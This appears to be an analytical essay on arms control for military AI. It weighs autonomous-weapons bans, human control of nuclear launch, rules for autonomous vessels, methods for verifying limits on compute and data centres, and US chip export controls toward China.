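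On November 21 the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold, writing for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, called the agreement a setback. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", while conceding that others might view it less favorably.

This outcome fits the criteria, but it was not hard to predict. Crootof and Watts, using their own lists, were already pessimistic a decade earlier. The consensus rule is also a simpler explanation, because one determined opponent was enough to stop the majority. The talks did not get far enough to test whether a ban would be clear or whether armies could obey it.

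Supporters could seek a treaty outside the convention, as the campaign against landmines did when the convention failed to produce a ban in the 1990s. They would probably get one, but without Russia and perhaps without the United States. Scharre and Lamberth would count that as success only if it changed how the states that make the weapons behave. Campaigners can reply that a treaty may create a stigma that also affects non-members. The landmine treaty had some of this effect for years, although the recent departures along Russia's border show how much such a treaty depends on its members feeling safe.

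US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires senior officials to review some systems. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress asked for regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports give legislators a chance to object but do not limit what the armed forces can use.

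Time may be running out for an early ban. Activists say that armed drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though ABC News reports that they have not been widely deployed. Software that only guides a drone to a target chosen by its pilot is a less clear case, and distinguishing the two would be the hardest part of writing a ban. If armies come to rely on this software, they will be slower to accept any rule that might cover it.

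### Human control over nuclear launch

Most nuclear powers would lose little by promising never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The exception is a government that fears a first strike could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter for this reason, although officers in a bunker are generally thought to have been responsible for the final step.

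Nuclear command meets some of the criteria for AI arms control because a mistaken launch would do enormous harm, few states have nuclear weapons, and those states already control them through tightly supervised procedures. Verification is the weak point because, according to Lamberth and Scharre, rivals probably could not observe what role AI plays in nuclear command.

How much verification matters depends on why a government would keep its promise. A state might want to break a promise not to use poison gas and hold back only because its enemy would retaliate. But a government has its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, even if it suspects its rivals of doing otherwise. A promise to do so may hold quite well even if nobody can check it, though it may also change very little.

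States have made more progress on nuclear launch than on autonomous weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The following month the US defence authorisation act made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action.

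Donald Trump and Xi have since discussed military AI more broadly. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi called for keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

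Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview, he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

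Taken literally, the first rule would forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile. The second would allow that, but would also allow a drone to hunt individual soldiers without supervision once a general had ordered the offensive. Neither rule defines "involved", and an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is involved in some sense. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

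The nuclear pledge of 2024 is narrower and clearer than the Shenzhen pledge, so the criteria suggest it should last longer. But it is still vague about AI that filters warnings or recommends a response. For example, a president who personally ordered a launch because a program wrongly reported incoming missiles would have kept the pledge.

A nuclear commitment would cover the three largest powers only if Russia also took part. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way talks in Shenzhen on the same day, for a little over an hour, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) reports that their declaration promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but contained no new arms-control agreement.

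### Autonomous vessels at sea

An agreement on autonomous vessels would set rules for how they behave near other ships, and perhaps for how an armed vessel should signal that it is about to escalate. Navies would still be free to build autonomous vessels. Lamberth and Scharre call such measures "low-hanging fruit".

The proposal scores well on most of the criteria. Other navies can watch how a vessel moves without knowing anything about its code. States could build on the international collision regulations, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea and existing agreements between the United States and China. Those two countries could start by themselves, and Lamberth and Scharre think their example would influence others.

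Compliance is difficult because a software fault could send a vessel across another ship's bow even if its owner intended to follow the rules. The rival navy might not know whether it was seeing a fault, a test of its reactions or a deliberate provocation. An agreement would therefore need a quick way to report and explain accidents as well as rules for avoiding them. The crisis-communications memorandum planned in September 2026 could help, but the one-page Chinese statement announcing it gave few details.

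The announced results of the September summit did not include rules for autonomous vessels, the proposal that scores best on feasibility. Leaders have given these rules less attention than a broad pledge that nobody can verify, which makes it harder to rely on the criteria to predict what states will agree to next.

Desirability explains part of this. Few people are horrified by a near-collision between two robot boats, so nobody campaigns for rules and leaders gain little by announcing them. The original incidents agreement followed years of dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships, and it may take serious accidents to create demand for a new one. A promise to keep humans in charge of war, by contrast, is popular and commits governments to almost nothing if its terms are vague. The criteria are better suited to judging whether a limit will hold than to predicting which limits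 governments will negotiate.

### Is AI arms control a mistake?

Some opponents think AI arms control would do harm even if states could agree on it. In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg called it a disastrous mistake. Much of the historical evidence behind the criteria can support that conclusion.

A limit that nobody can verify constrains honest states more than dishonest ones. Morrow found that democracies are slower to abandon the law of war after an enemy breaks it. If the same is true of limits on AI, a democracy that signs a ban could lose time and skill to a rival that secretly ignores it. The loss could be serious for a country like Ukraine, which relies on drones partly because it has fewer soldiers than its enemy. Autonomous weapons might also be better than frightened soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, and a ban would then lead to more civilian deaths.

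This is a strong argument against a broad ban on autonomous weapons, and a fairly strong one against a ban on those that target people. It is much weaker against the other two proposals. A country that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons is not obviously worse off if a rival lets a machine decide whether to use its own, and both are safer if neither does. Rules for avoiding collisions leave each navy's weapons intact, and each navy can see whether the other is following them.

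Supporters of early agreements also argue that if states wait until the military value of AI is clear, their armies will already depend on it. Lamberth and Scharre add that arms control diplomacy takes patience, noting that the leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss it. Modest agreements could build habits of cooperation before states attempt something harder. The Cold War offers some support for this, since early treaties between the superpowers helped produce later ones. But states can also guess wrong when they write early treaties, as they did with the 1899 rules on gas.

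Scharre's emphasis changed after the 2022 report. In the 2023 article, Lamberth and Scharre still recommend dialogue, shared norms and an incidents agreement, but they say the most important step is to shape AI technology so that it is easier to control. Much of their advice is about keeping China dependent on American chip technology, which would give Washington a way to enforce limits without China's consent.

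The two parts of that advice are in tension, because an incidents agreement needs China's cooperation and chip controls are meant to hold China back. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent insisted in an interview that competition over AI would not affect the pledge on human involvement, but also said that American companies must keep their lead. The Cold War superpowers agreed on arms limits while competing, but those limits covered weapons that both already had. China may be less willing to accept limits on military AI if it thinks those limits would make an American lead permanent.

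## How could states check that others are complying?

A missile that chooses its own target can look exactly like one that a soldier steers. Scharre and Lamberth point out that an outsider may see the sensors on an autonomous vehicle but not the algorithm that interprets their data. Even an inspector who reads the code learns only what the weapon could do that day, because its owner can install different software after the inspector leaves. Cheating on a missile treaty requires building missiles, but a state may need only a software update to break a limit on autonomy, and it can send that update to many weapons at once.

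Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and they did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this case with AI software, for which nobody has a comparable measurement. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

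### The trade-off between transparency and security

A state could in theory remove all doubt about its compliance by letting its rival look at everything. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom do. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

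For a deal that relies on intelligence gathering alone, the condition for deterrence is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. Success gives the cheating state W, its payoff from a conflict fought with the new weapons, instead of V, its payoff if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is what the state risks by cheating. S is the most its rival can offer it for complying, drawn from what both save by avoiding an arms race or war. The state loses that reward if it succeeds in arming, which everyone sees, or if its rival detects an unfinished attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts future payoffs.

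This condition sets a minimum for τ, which is higher when a state can arm quickly or when the new weapon would matter a great deal. Inspections can raise τ, but they may also expose other secrets, such as a base's weak points, so there is a limit to how much access a state can safely allow. If the minimum is above that limit, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could agree to enough inspections.

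Their evidence comes from Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Three cases can't show how often the trade-off is decisive, but these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

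Software makes the trade-off between monitoring and security worse. States need closer monitoring because a rival can change code quickly and because military code can closely resemble civilian code. But closer monitoring is also riskier for the state being inspected, since an inspector who reads a drone's code to check whether it selects its own targets may also learn how it recognises them, and therefore how to fool it.

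According to Uppsala University (2026), nearly 40 percent of all arms control agreements have no oversight. The model can explain some of these, because a state that would gain little by cheating needs little monitoring. The ban on biological weapons has no verification system partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States are unlikely to accept so little monitoring of military AI if they expect it to decide wars.

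### Inspecting weapons and their software

Lamberth and Scharre discuss four ways to verify limits on AI. The most direct is to let outsiders examine the weapons. States already accept intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors might eventually protect secrets by using tools that test how a program behaves without revealing the program.

These tools would not prevent a later software update. One remedy is to fit weapons with devices that continuously monitor the software and alert inspectors to any change. But if an army improved its software on the eve of a conflict, the alert could convince its rivals that it was cheating. Another remedy is to fix the permitted functions in hardware, using read-only memory or chips designed for a single task, but then the army can't easily correct a fault or adapt to a new kind of jamming.

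Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) considered more detailed options in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Inspectors could confirm that a weapon's AI has no way to operate the trigger. A remote computer could still send the command to fire, but the weapon would then need a working communications link, which would limit its autonomy. Inspectors could also confirm that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. Both checks seem technically possible, but states may refuse them because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy devise countermeasures.

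A less intrusive option is for weapons to keep tamper-evident logs, which a neutral body would examine later, perhaps years after the fighting. This might deter some misuse but would come too late to reassure an enemy during the war. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. If they are right, a ban on autonomous weapons would have to depend mainly on stigma or the weapons' low military value.

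### Limiting what rivals can see

States could instead regulate physical features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, range or payload. For example, if they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones, including piloted ones. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because a rule covering only missiles with nuclear warheads would have been harder to verify.

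Broadening a rule in this way makes it easier to verify, but states must give up more to comply. To prove that it had no autonomous drones, a country like Ukraine would have to give up piloted drones that it relies on. The missile precedent is also only partly reassuring, because few people would mistake a ballistic missile for a civilian product, whereas a soldier can arm a hobby drone by attaching a grenade.

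Rules on behaviour let states build and program what they like, provided the machines act within agreed limits. Lamberth and Scharre compare this to the attempt to keep bombers away from cities, which restricted how air forces used aircraft, not the aircraft themselves. Such rules suit autonomous ships but not AI in nuclear command, which rivals can't observe. Even a ship that has kept its distance for years could behave differently after one software update, so its peacetime behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do in a crisis.

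### Why chips are easier to control

The remaining approach is to limit compute, the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI models. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that counting and capping weapons, the usual method of arms control, doesn't suit AI because states are really competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to counting "AI weapons", but a weaker one to limiting compute, which is one of those inputs and consists of physical objects.

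Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and that just three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. A government that controls one of these steps can affect production abroad. In 2020, for example, the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment.

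Control works best while developers are training a model, because training takes far more compute than using the finished model. The compute used to train leading models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. It doubled every six months, or every ten months for the largest models, while hardware took about two and a half years to double in performance, so developers needed ever more chips. When Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023, estimates put the final training run for the largest models at millions of dollars, possibly tens of millions. Controls could work even if a few chips were smuggled, because those would not be enough to train such a model.

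Better algorithms gradually weaken this kind of control. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every nine months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 6,250 in three years. A fixed limit would cover fewer and fewer of the runs that matter.

Trained models can also spread without the chips that produced them. Developers released an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3 after 14 months and of DALL·E after 15, and Meta's LLaMA leaked onto the message board 4chan. Anyone with a copy can adapt it for a new purpose without repeating the expensive training. Lamberth and Scharre therefore want export controls on some trained models as well as chips, and stronger cyber security for the companies that train them, though neither measure would recall a model that is already public.

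Newer "reasoning" models can gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer a question. This weakens rules about training but gives governments another reason to track chips, since running such models on a large scale also takes many chips.

Compute limits are poorly suited to controlling many of the weapons that worry campaigners. The software that guides a small drone to its target can run on a modest chip and probably doesn't have to be trained in a giant data centre. Scharre and Lamberth accept that chip controls make sense only if the chips are essential to the prohibited capability. Compute limits are more relevant to large general-purpose models, which might help armies plan operations or carry out cyberattacks.

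### Checking data centres and finding hidden ones

States can't yet verify detailed rules about what happens inside a rival's data centre, but Harack and colleagues think states could do so after a few years of serious work. In their scheme, equipment in the data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the content of the data it handles without revealing it. The operator would later take the original data to a neutral data centre that both states had helped build and secure. Computers there would check the data against the commitments, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

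Some AI chips already have security features that could produce these commitments. Adding new features to chips would take several years, and nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices in the network could be simpler and therefore easier for both sides to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster of computers at its connection to the outside world.

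Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could set up monitoring at a few important data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years. But even a perfect monitor in a declared data centre would reveal nothing about an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that as dangerous AI required fewer chips, the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail.

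| Task | Main methods | Effect of needing fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Watch declared data centres | Inspectors, cameras, monitoring of power and networks | Still works, but costs more |
| Track new chips | Records from factory to data centre, export controls | Still works until small secret factories become possible |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites, power records, spies, whistleblowers | Fails first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings |

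The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but the large data centres it had identified housed only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI used public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A training run that had shrunk to 6,250 H100s could escape notice.

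If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. This is a good reason to start tracking early, before more chips go unaccounted for.

The nuclear record is fairly encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest systems for verifying limits on nuclear proliferation, arsenals and tests. Under earlier systems, inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb before governments strengthened the rules. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. The nuclear record may look better than it should, since it can't include violations that nobody discovered. But it suggests that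 states need not wait for a perfect system, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

### Three inspections or seven

Better technology may not be enough to produce an agreement. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) draws lessons from the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each government based its number on a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept, not on a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

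Opponents of a full ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects similar arguments about AI. Opponents of a limit on training runs could treat every imaginable way to hide a run as proof that the limit cannot be verified.

Daley considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size. A government afraid of spying would restrict what inspectors could see. That would leave doubts about compliance, so sceptics in the other country would demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying. Better AI monitoring could speed up this cycle and make an agreement harder to reach, because a system that can detect a secret training run can also combine power use, chip failures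 and hiring records to work out how fast a laboratory is progressing.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. Daley also recommends that the two countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and AI would need much shorter cycles. Detection also needs to be fast, because discovering a forbidden training run won't prevent the model's spread if someone has already copied it.

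### Agreement or denial?

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as "agreements that states make" to control weapons. Yet their chip strategy does not depend on an agreement with China. They want the United States and its allies to keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, hold back China's production of advanced chips, protect American companies' dominance of key parts of the supply chain, and track chips to prevent diversion. They also want the US government to regulate large-scale computing at home so that banned users can't rent it.

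Scharre and Lamberth argue that today's policies will determine whether anyone can control compute later. In 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together had 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. If they lose that position, states enforcing a future agreement will have fewer points at which to stop a violator.

There is some precedent for calling chip controls arms control. Lamberth and Scharre count nonproliferation as a form of it and regard the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to limit missile exports, as a success. The chip controls coordinated among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands are similar. But the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also depends on the consent of the states that give up nuclear weapons in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Chip controls offer China no comparable bargain and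 don't limit the US military's own use of AI.

The strategy could also defeat itself. Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that countries cut off from a vital technology try harder to make their own. The 2023 article added that equipment makers had a commercial incentive to redesign their products without American technology, because China was importing more than $400 billion worth of chips a year. At the time, the controls affected only about 1 percent of the Chinese chip market, but that share was likely to grow as the most advanced chips of the day became ordinary. Lamberth and Scharre therefore prefer keeping China dependent to cutting it off completely. But Beijing has a strong reason to end a dependence that Washington openly plans to use against it.

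Denying countries AI chips could still make a later agreement more likely, because it limits how many countries can make advanced chips and gives Washington something to trade. Export controls on AI chips appear in three of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed. In the system they describe, the controls would stop chips from leaving the monitored area, so a country could get chips by joining and accepting inspections. China has no such reason to join if the controls apply to it whatever it does.

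Denying China chips could also make agreement less likely. If denial succeeds, the United States may expect a lasting lead, and Daley argues that a country with such a lead has little reason to accept monitoring. If it fails, China will have its own supply chain, which American officials can't track or shut off. Disputes over export controls also contributed to the failure of the talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons. Chip controls are therefore most likely to help if Washington offers to relax them in return for verified limits while China still needs the chips, but the 2023 strategy contains no such offer.
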